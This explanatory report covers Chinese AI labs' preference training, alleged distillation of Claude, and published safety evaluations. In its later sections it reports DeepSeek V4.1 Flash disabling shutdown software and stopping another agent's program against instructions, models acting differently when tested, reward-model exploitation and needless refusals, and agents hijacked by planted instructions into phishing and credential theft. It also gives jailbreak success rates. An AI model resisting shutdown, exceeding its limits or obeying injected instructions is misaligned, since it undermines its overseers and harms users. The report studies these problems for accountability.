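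Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which a Stanford team published in May 2023, spread faster. DPO removes the separate reward model from RLHF. In InstructGPT, each answer earned its score minus a penalty, $\beta$ times the logarithm of how much likelier the answer had become since the supervised stage. Training can't improve any further once this penalised score is the same for every answer to a prompt. If one answer still had a higher penalised score than the rest, making it more likely would raise the average. At that point, an answer's score must equal $\beta \ln R$ plus a constant, where $R$ is the number of times likelier it has become. The formula for human preferences uses only the difference between two scores, so the constant cancels:

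$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\ln R_A - \ln R_B)}}$$

The model's own probabilities now replace the reward model. Before training, both values of $R$ are 1 and the formula gives 50%. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1, and training makes the preferred answer 100 times likelier and the rejected one 100 times less likely. The formula then gives about 72%, and the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.34. Raising the probability of each token by only 4.7% makes a hundred-token answer about 100 times likelier.

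Direct preference optimization (DPO) requires a supervised model and a set of comparisons between responses, but no reinforcement learning. In January 2024, seven months after the Stanford paper that introduced DPO, DeepSeek reported using it for its first large chat model. Alibaba used it for Qwen1.5 a month later.

Training code spread in the same way. In April 2023 Microsoft released DeepSpeed-Chat, software for running all three stages of InstructGPT's training. ByteDance's engineers credit DeepSpeed-Chat, Nvidia's NeMo-Aligner and an independent project called OpenRLHF as inspirations for verl, the reinforcement learning software they published in 2024. By January 2025 a group at Berkeley was using verl to reproduce DeepSeek's R1 training on a small scale. American companies also build on Chinese models. According to *A Chinese Pink Floyd fan* (O'Brien, 2026), Anysphere, the San Francisco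 company behind the coding tool Cursor, has acknowledged building one of its top products on Moonshot's K2.5. Some resemblances between American and Chinese systems may therefore have a Chinese source.

These cases are traceable only because the labs chose to name what they had used. A lab that learned something from a new employee would have no reason to cite it, so published reports may overstate the importance of papers.

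### What Moonshot's accusers have published

In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's answers without permission. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributes over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Moonshot's share is tiny compared with the text used in the first stage of a model's training, but it is about 260 times the number of prompts OpenAI used for InstructGPT's supervised stage.

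According to Anthropic, Moonshot targeted Claude's skills in agentic reasoning, tool use, coding, data analysis, operating a computer and interpreting images, and later tried to reconstruct the reasoning behind Claude's answers. Anthropic doesn't list conversation, advice or refusals among the targets.

Anthropic linked the accounts to Moonshot because data attached to the requests matched the public profiles of senior staff. It published neither the names nor the data, so outsiders can't check the match. Anthropic also competes with Moonshot, and it used the same post to argue for American controls on chip exports.

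The White House made a more specific claim on 22 July, six days after K3's launch, when its science and technology policy director, Michael Kratsios, wrote on X: "We have information that Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic's Fable". Washington Examiner's *White House accuses Chinese Moonshot AI model of stealing US technology* also quotes him as saying that Moonshot had an internal platform for switching between ways of reaching American models to avoid detection. He didn't publish the information he referred to. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) lists three other senior officials who made similar claims, but OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman thought it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had copied GPT. Researchers interviewed in Shen's *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (2026) pointed to the lack of evidence.

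The best public evidence at that point was K3's own behaviour. The Insider, a Russian news site, describes a screenshot in which K3 introduces itself as Claude. It also reports that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found that K3 did this in a significant share of its answers. K3 had probably trained on text that Claude wrote. But the web contains a lot of such text, which a company could collect without opening fraudulent accounts. That explanation becomes less plausible the more often K3 calls itself Claude.

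Anthropic gave much more detail two months later in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which attributes over 23 million exchanges between May and July to Moonshot, and over 151 million to Alibaba. The report accuses Moonshot of secretly passing customers' requests to Claude (nearly 300,000 in one ten-day period), presenting the replies as Kimi's, and saving some of these exchanges for training. The case study on Moonshot mentions Claude's Opus models but not Fable, though the introduction refers to one distillation case involving a Fable or Mythos-class model. So the September report strengthens the general accusation more than Kratsios's claim about Fable.

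Eight outside researchers from seven institutions have also suggested in a paper that Moonshot may have found a way to obtain American models' hidden reasoning, according to The Stack's *Stolen valor*.

US security agencies went further on 8 September, in an advisory that CyberScoop quotes as calling distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of Chinese companies' AI strategy. This claim is harder to establish than the number of exchanges, because it depends on how good the models would have been without them. MeriTalk lists the six companies named: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. ByteDance's absence fits its co-founder's reported dislike of distillation, but it could also mean that the company distilled models without being detected.

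OpenAI has since linked Moonshot to a campaign to extract hidden reasoning from OpenAI's models. Business Today's *ChatGPT copied to train Kimi AI?* raises the possibility that this helped to train K3. Most of the extraction probably came too late for that. The campaign allegedly began on 1 July, but OpenAI saw the surge of up to 16,000 requests on 24 and 25 July, more than a week after K3's launch. OpenAI isn't sure that everyone involved belonged to one group, and links only a core group to Moonshot.

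### Moonshot's replies

Huang Zhenxin, who runs Moonshot's enterprise business, denied the rumours on 21 July, the day before Kratsios's post. According to National Business Daily, he said that K3's gains came from original changes to its architecture and that K3 was not a distilled copy of an existing model. The article also reports that Dean Ball of OpenAI, who was attacking K3 at the time, conceded that distillation could not account for its performance.

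Huang's answer doesn't rule out copying, because a company can design a new architecture, train it from scratch and still use answers from another company's model in post-training, the stage that matters for alignment.

According to 华尔街见闻's *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*, Moonshot employee Randy Xia replied to Kratsios's post that Fable had come out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July. He joked that training a frontier model in 15 days would be a Guinness record. ASCII.jp's *中国AI「Kimi K3」、Fableを蒸留？* (2026) reports similar doubts from others.

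Xia's point is a good argument against the idea that Moonshot built K3 out of Fable, but a weaker one against the idea that Moonshot added some of Fable's answers near the end of K3's training, since two weeks is long enough for a round of supervised training on an existing model. The 15 days may also be an underestimate, because Anthropic's safety report on Fable 5 dates from 9 June. The timeline also doesn't rule out copying from earlier Claude models, which Moonshot could have been doing for much longer.

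Moonshot declined to comment on the September report, according to NDTV Profit's *Moonshot Secretly Routed User Requests Through Claude, Anthropic Says*. China's Commerce Ministry had recently said that accusations of industrial-scale distillation had "no factual or legal basis".

It now looks likely that Moonshot used Claude on a large scale, since Anthropic, OpenAI and the US government all describe something similar and outside researchers have found hints of it. These sources are not fully independent, because American labs and agencies share information about distillation. How much of the copied material went into any released Kimi model, and whether it included Fable's answers, is still a matter of allegation.

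### How copied answers can carry manners and refusals

Suppose a lab collects Claude's replies to 100 requests for help getting into a neighbour's wifi. Claude declined 90 times, explaining the legal risk, and helped 10 times. The lab then trains its own model to imitate the replies. If that model declines with probability $p$, its average loss (counting only the choice between declining and helping) is

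$$-(0.9 \ln p + 0.1 \ln(1-p))$$

The loss is 0.69 at $p = 0.5$ and reaches its minimum, about 0.33, at $p = 0.9$. The model therefore learns to decline about as often as Claude does and to give Claude's reasons, even if nobody at the lab has written a rule about wifi or understands how Anthropic trained Claude to refuse.

If the engineers delete the 90 refusals as useless, all the remaining replies help with the break-in, and the model learns to help every time. The same collection of answers can therefore produce a model as cautious as Claude or one far less cautious.

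This may be why accounts of copied safeguards conflict. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Berkeley researchers found that models trained on ChatGPT's answers became less toxic and picked up its confident style, but much less of its knowledge. Anthropic, however, says Claude's safeguards don't transfer. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns more cautiously that copying may reproduce a model's capabilities without its safety measures. In April, Kratsios also warned that distillation could strip out protections meant to keep answers "ideologically neutral and truth-seeking", according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Some of Claude's protection comes from separate classifiers that block requests, which a lab can't copy by collecting answers.

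If Kimi copied values from Claude's outputs, those values were probably visible in the text. In a 2025 experiment on "subliminal learning," researchers trained a model to favor owls and had it write lists of numbers. A second model trained on those lists also came to favor owls more. The effect appeared when the two shared a base model and generally disappeared when they didn't. Kimi and Claude have different base models, so Kimi is unlikely to have picked up Anthropic's values from coding answers that don't express them. Ordinary conversations would be more likely to pass on values, and the customer requests that Moonshot allegedly sent to Claude may have included some.

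K3 readily helps with cyberattacks, which suggests that it did not pick up Claude's refusals in that area. Moonshot may never have collected those refusals, or it may have removed them or overridden them with later training.

A lab can also train its model on another model's grades. Anthropic says DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against rubrics, so that it served as a reward model. This would push DeepSeek's model towards the kinds of answers Claude grades highly, even if DeepSeek's engineers didn't know why those answers scored well. DeepSeek also allegedly asked Claude for "censorship-safe alternatives" to politically sensitive questions. It probably used these outputs from an American model to train its own models to follow Chinese political restrictions and steer users away from those subjects.

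Copied outputs would not reveal Anthropic's training method, because an engineer can't work out a reward formula or a list of rubrics from a finished answer. But the engineer could ask Claude for advice, and Anthropic says Alibaba used Claude to help develop its reinforcement learning environments.

### Do K3's weak cyber results point to copying?

Kimi K3 nearly matched the leading American models on general tests but did much worse at turning software flaws into working attacks. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may be the reason. Anthropic's classifiers block advanced requests about cyberattacks, so a collection of Claude's answers would include few on that subject, and a model trained on it would pick up Claude's coding ability but not its skill at writing attacks.

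Distillation is a plausible explanation, but so is an ordinary lag. The Decoder reports an earlier UK AISI estimate that open models trail the best closed ones by four to seven months in cyber skills, and notes that K3's results fit that pattern. If K3 is about as far behind as expected, its results can mostly be explained without distillation.

The comparison with GLM-5.2 doesn't help either. It scored lower than K3, but US agencies accuse its maker, Z.ai, of distillation as well. A useful comparison would need a model with K3's general ability from a company that nobody accuses of copying.

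Anthropic's own research also casts doubt on the mechanism. The company found that a model distilled from a frontier model can gain dangerous cyber or biological capabilities even when the copied exchanges contain little about those subjects, because general reasoning carries over. Anthropic has an interest in stressing the danger, and K3's scores could still fit a partial gain in cyber skill. But if copying can produce either strong or weak cyber results, weak results are poor evidence of copying.

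If 80% of heavily distilled models and 70% of other Chinese models would show K3's pattern (both figures are invented), someone who initially thought distillation 50% likely should raise that estimate to about 53% after seeing the pattern.

A better test would compare subjects that Claude's classifiers block with equally difficult ones that they don't. If distillation is responsible, K3 should also be unusually weak in the blocked parts of biology, and the gap between blocked and unblocked subjects should be larger than in models trained without Claude. Even a clear result would be evidence about K3's skills, and would be little help in working out where its manners or refusals came from.

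### Why returnees could still matter

Papers describe many more methods than a lab can try. By early 2025, a lab could choose among PPO, DPO, GRPO and many variants, each with published results in its favour. Someone who had seen some of these methods fail at Google could save a Chinese lab months. In 1990, the economists Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal argued that a company's ability to use outside knowledge, which they called "absorptive capacity", depends on what its people already know.

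Distillation also takes judgement about which answers to collect, whether to keep the refusals and how far to trust another model's grades. A returnee who had worked on refusals might see the danger in deleting them or decide that they annoyed users.

The experience needn't be American, since Yu Bowen gained his at Alibaba. Outsiders would also struggle to see when a returnee's advice had helped a lab avoid a dead end, because the lab would have nothing to publish about it.

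## Do labs led by people trained in China behave differently?

Labs whose leaders trained in China have published about as much on preference training and safety testing as Moonshot, and more on safety than ByteDance Seed. This suggests that these practices did not come mainly through returnees, since labs without a returnee leader would then have published less about them.

Chinese labs generally publish little about safety, though. The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases* reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis counted 857 models released by nine Chinese companies between 2021 and 15 September 2026. Only 31 had a published safety result for that specific model, and nine of those results were out by launch. The companies include Moonshot and StepFun, which returnees run, as well as DeepSeek and Z.ai. The percentage may make them look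 worse than they are, since developers release many sizes and variants of a model and few would test each one separately. SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for American companies.

### How DeepSeek trains on preferences

DeepSeek is the best control, though some of its staff have American experience. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, studied at Zhejiang University.

*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how DeepSeek trained its best-known reasoning model. R1 learned mostly from rewards for correct answers. DeepSeek added rewards for pleasing and safe answers only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because longer training on them led the model to exploit the reward model.

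DeepSeek trained its reward model for helpfulness on 66,000 pairs of answers. It used its own V3 model to rank them instead of paying people. V3 judged each pair four times, with the order of the answers shuffled, and DeepSeek averaged the results. It kept only pairs with a clear winner, and balanced the lengths of winning and losing answers so that the reward model wouldn't learn to prefer long ones. The judging prompt came from Arena-Hard, a benchmark from Berkeley.

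For safety, DeepSeek collected 106,000 prompts with answers labelled "safe" or "unsafe" under its own guidelines. It trained this reward model on single answers, whereas Anthropic's Constitutional AI had used pairs for harmlessness. Suppose two answers to a request for a bomb recipe both give the recipe, but one adds a warning. A reward model trained on pairs learns that the answer with the warning is better. If it scores that answer 3 and the other 1, its loss is only

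$$-\ln\frac{1}{1+e^{-(3-1)}} \approx 0.13$$

so it has little reason to change, and the chatbot could earn a high score for a recipe with a warning attached. With labels, both answers are unsafe. DeepSeek doesn't print its formula, but the usual loss for an unsafe answer with score $r$ is $\ln(1+e^{r})$, which gives 3.05 and 1.31 here. Training would push both scores down.

Each general prompt belonged to either the helpfulness set or the safety set, so no answer earned both kinds of reward. A needless refusal of a prompt in the safety set could therefore score well. In the first version of the paper, from January 2025, DeepSeek reported that R1 did worse than V3 on a set of short factual questions in Chinese, and attributed this mainly to refusals R1 had learned in safety training.

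The final stage raised R1's score from 62.1 to 87.6 on AlpacaEval, a test in which a model judge picks the better answer, and from 75.6 to 92.3 on Arena-Hard. An earlier round of reinforcement learning, aimed at reasoning, had barely changed the AlpacaEval score and had lowered the Arena-Hard score. Moonshot has not published similar before-and-after figures for K2's critic.

This is recognisably the same family of methods that American labs use, though the team's core contributors all took their degrees in China. Some American influence may also have come through the training data. DeepSeek acknowledges that the web pages it collected for V3 contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, but denies deliberately including synthetic data from OpenAI.

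### DeepSeek's safety report

The January 2025 version of DeepSeek's R1 paper included no real safety evaluation. The version *Nature* published that September included one, after the journal's referees had pointed out the gap. So a Western institution influenced what DeepSeek disclosed, but through peer review rather than through researchers' training.

DeepSeek used six public benchmarks, including a collection of attacks on Anthropic's models, and 1,120 questions of its own. The questions cover 28 topics, with 20 in Chinese and 20 in English on each. Some concern subjects that American lists rarely include, such as fidelity in marriage and the treatment of elderly relatives. To test jailbreaks, DeepSeek combined its questions with 2,232 hostile templates. OpenAI's GPT-4o judged the answers.

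DeepSeek tested R1 with and without the filter it runs on its own service. The filter first looks for keywords in what the user typed. If it finds one, V3 checks the conversation against eleven written standards, and the system can withdraw the reply. Most of the standards would be familiar at an American lab, since they cover weapons, hacking, self-harm and hate speech. Others are more characteristic of China, such as complying with "relevant local policies" and not teaching people to get around network restrictions.

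| Model | Unsafe answers, plain questions | Refusals, plain questions | Unsafe answers, jailbreaks | Refusals, jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 without filter | 25.2% | 5.6% | 85.9% | 1.9% |
| R1 with filter | 8.5% | 27.3% | 4.3% | 87.3% |
| Alibaba's Qwen2.5 | 13.8% | 5.4% | 29.7% | 25.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7% | 3.6% | 26.2% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o | 22.0% | 17.1% | 30.4% | 57.3% |

Under attack, R1's safety comes almost entirely from the filter, which works by refusing nearly everything. Only 8.4% of the jailbreak prompts got an answer that was both safe and useful, compared with about 52% for Claude. Anyone who downloads R1 gets the version in the first row.

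DeepSeek's claim that R1 handles questions about illegal conduct "exceptionally well" is true only with the filter on. Without it, 28.9% of R1's answers in that category were unsafe, the highest share of any model in the comparison.

DeepSeek's report is still more informative than Moonshot's on K2. It includes American models and separates the model from the filter, and Moonshot did neither. But it came out eight months after R1, long after people had downloaded the weights. It also has no category for political content and doesn't measure how much R1 could help someone build a weapon.

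### What outsiders found

American government testers reached a similar result in the same month. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* covers three DeepSeek models and four American ones. R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on R1-0528 were 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them from their task. In simulations, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails and stole login credentials.

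The announcement quotes the US commerce secretary calling reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted", so the agency was not neutral. But DeepSeek itself reported a jailbreak figure of 85.9%, which is almost as bad as the agency's.

Open weights don't explain this gap well. One of the four American models, OpenAI's gpt-oss, also has open weights. If the 8% is an average over all four, gpt-oss complied with at most 32% of the requests, even if the other three refused everything.

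DeepSeek's safeguards have improved since. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reports that Fangcun AI, a Beijing group whose core members come from Tsinghua University, ran 34 tests on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in October 2026. The model did better than earlier V4 versions in several tests, including ones about blackmail and dangerous tools. When it was only warned that it was about to be shut down, it disabled the shutdown software in 39% of runs, compared with 2% when it was told to allow the shutdown. In a long task, it stopped another agent's program to free up memory, though it had been told not to interfere. It often seemed to recognise that it was being tested, so it may behave differently in ordinary use.

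Moonshot warns of much the same fault in K3, which it calls "excessive proactiveness." Only one of the two companies has a founder with an American doctorate, so a shared cause is more likely, such as heavy training on long tasks that reward finishing the job.

Weak safeguards also matter less in a weaker model. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* put that model about eight months behind the frontier in April 2026.

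### Z.ai and Qwen

Z.ai published both kinds of work before Moonshot did. In April 2024, its researchers and colleagues at Tsinghua described how they trained the ChatGLM assistant on human comparisons with PPO and DPO, and how they stopped the reward model from favouring long answers. That June, the GLM-4 report included results from SafetyBench, a multiple-choice safety test that Tsinghua researchers designed. GLM-4 scored about as well as Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus and slightly below OpenAI's GPT-4 models. Multiple-choice questions test whether a model can recognise what is safe, which is easier than resisting a determined user. Two years later, CAISI found that GLM-5.2, like K3, would help develop software attacks.

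Alibaba's Qwen team published its main safety work under Lin Junyang, who studied at Peking University and made his career at Alibaba. The 2024 Qwen2 report compared the model's harmful answers with GPT-4's. *Qwen3 Technical Report* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes rewards from fixed rules, from a model that compares answers with a reference, and from a reward model trained on human preferences. (This Yang is An Yang of Alibaba, not Moonshot's founder.) The Qwen3 report's core contributors include Zhou Jingren, who came from Microsoft, so Qwen under Lin also had some foreign experience.

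Later in 2025 the team released Qwen3Guard, a set of open-weight models that classify prompts and replies as safe, controversial or unsafe. Companies can choose a strict mode, which treats controversial cases as unsafe, or a loose mode, which treats them as safe. The content categories include politically sensitive topics, which few American classifiers cover. Alibaba also used Qwen3Guard as a reward in training a small chat model, and penalized refusals so that the model didn't learn to decline everything.

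*Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) gives an average F1 score of 90.0 for Alibaba's largest Qwen3Guard classifier on seven sets of English prompts. F1 falls when a classifier misses harmful prompts or flags harmless ones. For each set, Alibaba used the score from whichever mode did better, strict or loose. With strict mode throughout, the average is about 86. Loose mode did better on two of the sets, one of them from OpenAI, so the Western tests differ in how strict a filter scores best.

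Competitors' tests support the view that Qwen was relatively careful in this period. Qwen3 came first in Moonshot's safety comparison, ahead of K2 and both DeepSeek models. In DeepSeek's tests, Qwen2.5 gave fewer unsafe answers than GPT-4o and came close to Claude. Qwen, whose technical lead trained in China, did best of the Chinese labs in both comparisons.

### Alibaba and Tencent after their new hires

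Before-and-after comparisons are possible at two labs. At Alibaba, Zhou Hao took over post-training when Lin left in March 2026, and at Tencent, Yao Shunyu arrived in December 2025.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) offers one rough measure for Alibaba. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from AI, has seven outside experts grade companies on 37 indicators. Between the winter 2025 and summer 2026 editions, Alibaba Cloud stayed at D-, while Z.ai fell from D to D- and DeepSeek from D to F. The index counts D as 1.0, D- as 0.7 and F as 0, so the two labs without a new leader fell by an average of 0.65 points. The difference-in-differences calculation would put the effect of Alibaba's change of leader at +0.65 points.

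Crediting Zhou Hao with that change would be a mistake. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, less than three months after he took over. The experts graded the whole company, including its whistleblowing rules and its approach to military customers, which a head of post-training doesn't control. The new edition also added two indicators. Letter grades also make small changes look larger than they are, since Z.ai and Alibaba now have almost identical scores of 0.88 and 0.87.

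Alibaba isn't known to have published anything on safety since March that resembles Google's practice more closely than Qwen3Guard did.

Tencent gives even less to compare. Its November 2024 report on Hunyuan-Large, published more than a year before Yao arrived, described preference training with DPO. No safety evaluation of a main Hunyuan model is known from before or after his arrival. The best-documented change under Yao is to Tencent's training systems.

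It is too early to judge either man's effect on safety. Seed set up its alignment department 20 months after Wu Yonghui joined. If Tencent and Alibaba took as long, comparable changes would appear in August and September 2027.

### Shanghai AI Laboratory

Shanghai AI Laboratory, the only one of these labs with a published framework for extreme risks, is led by a returnee. Zhou Bowen, who became its director in 2024, took his doctorate at the University of Colorado and worked for IBM's research division in the United States. In July 2025 the laboratory published its Frontier AI Risk Management Framework with Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that specialises in AI safety.

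The framework sets two thresholds for each risk. Crossing the yellow line is an early warning that the developer should strengthen its protections and limit deployment. Crossing the red line means the risk is intolerable and the developer should suspend development or deployment. Google's alert thresholds and critical levels work similarly.

The laboratory then tested existing models in seven areas, including cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, manipulation and self-replication. No model crossed a red line. Most crossed the yellow line for persuasion, and the researchers couldn't rule out that models had also crossed it for biological and chemical risks.

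Zhou Bowen can't have learned to write this kind of policy at IBM, because he left in 2017, six years before Anthropic published the first one. By 2025, anyone could read Anthropic's, OpenAI's and Google's versions. His predecessor at the laboratory, Tang Xiao'ou, had also trained in America, earning a doctorate at MIT. The laboratory published a form of RLHF for its InternLM2 model in March 2024, before Zhou Bowen took over.

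He may still have made safety a higher priority. Under him, the laboratory also trained SafeWork-R1 from Alibaba's Qwen2.5, using automatic checks for safety and values as well as knowledge.

State backing is at least as good an explanation. The laboratory was founded with government support and doesn't depend on selling a chatbot, so it loses little by promising to stop at a red line. It also belongs to the China AI Safety and Development Association, which China presents as its counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes, and having a framework helps it in that role. According to The Indian Express, the risks listed in the latest version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework include models that deceive evaluators or gain access to resources without permission. But SemiAnalysis notes that the government's framework imposes no mandatory duties linked to a model's capability. That may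 be why a state laboratory has published thresholds while the companies haven't.

### The grades and the comparison table

The best-known outside grades, from the Future of Life Institute, can't show whether returnees do better, because the three Chinese companies in its index built their models with teams whose leaders trained in China. The institute doesn't grade Moonshot, ByteDance, Tencent or Shanghai AI Laboratory.

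The grades also partly measure how willing a company is to answer questions, because taking part in the institute's survey is one of the 37 indicators. Z.ai completed the survey, while Alibaba and DeepSeek didn't respond, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

Chinese law deserves some of the credit. Asia Financial's *Chinese Firms Fare Worst As Study Finds AI Majors Fail Safety Test* reports that reviewers for the winter edition praised China's binding rules on labelling AI content and reporting incidents, which they said gave Chinese companies "stronger baseline accountability" on some indicators. In the summer edition, Z.ai and Alibaba each got C- for current harms, above Meta's D-. All three Chinese companies failed on risk assessment, which includes tests for dangerous capabilities.

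Experience at a large American lab doesn't guarantee a good score. The lowest score, 0.33, went to the French company Mistral, whose founders came from Google DeepMind and Meta. They left in 2023, before either company had a framework for extreme risks, but they had worked there more recently than Yang had.

| Lab | Leader's background | Preference method published | Safety evaluation published | Risk framework published | Latest outside grade or test |
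|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Liang Wenfeng, trained in China | Yes | R1, eight months after release | None | F |
| Z.ai | Tang Jie, a founder, trained in China | Yes, 2024 | GLM-4, 2024 | None | D- |
| Alibaba Qwen | Lin Junyang, trained in China, until March 2026; Zhou Hao, from Google, now heads post-training | Yes | Qwen2, 2024; Qwen3Guard, 2025 | None | D- |
| Moonshot | Yang Zhilin, American doctorate | Yes | K2, 2025; none for K2.5 or K3 | None known | No grade; K3's safeguards didn't stop cyberattacks in British and American tests |
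| ByteDance Seed | Wu Yonghui, American doctorate, Google | Yes | None known for Doubao | None known | No grade |
| Tencent | Yao Shunyu, American doctorate, OpenAI | Yes, before Yao | None known | None known | No grade |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Zhou Bowen, American doctorate, IBM | Yes, before Zhou Bowen | Yes, 2025 | Yes, 2025 | No grade |

### What seven labs can show

All seven labs have published a preference method, so the third column can't distinguish returnee-led labs from the others. The only risk framework comes from a returnee-led lab. But if we count Alibaba under Lin, four of the seven labs had returnee leaders, so a framework assigned to a lab at random would have a 57% chance of belonging to one of them.

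For safety evaluations, the difference is reversed. The two labs with no known evaluations, Seed and Tencent, both have returnee leaders. Four of the seven labs are returnee-led, so two labs picked at random would both be returnee-led 29% of the time (6 of 21 possible pairs). Even a perfect split, in which all four returnee-led labs had a practice and the other three lacked it, would occur by chance 1 time in 35.

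These calculations also treat the labs as seven separate cases, but the labs borrow methods, models and staff from one another, which could hide a returnee's influence.
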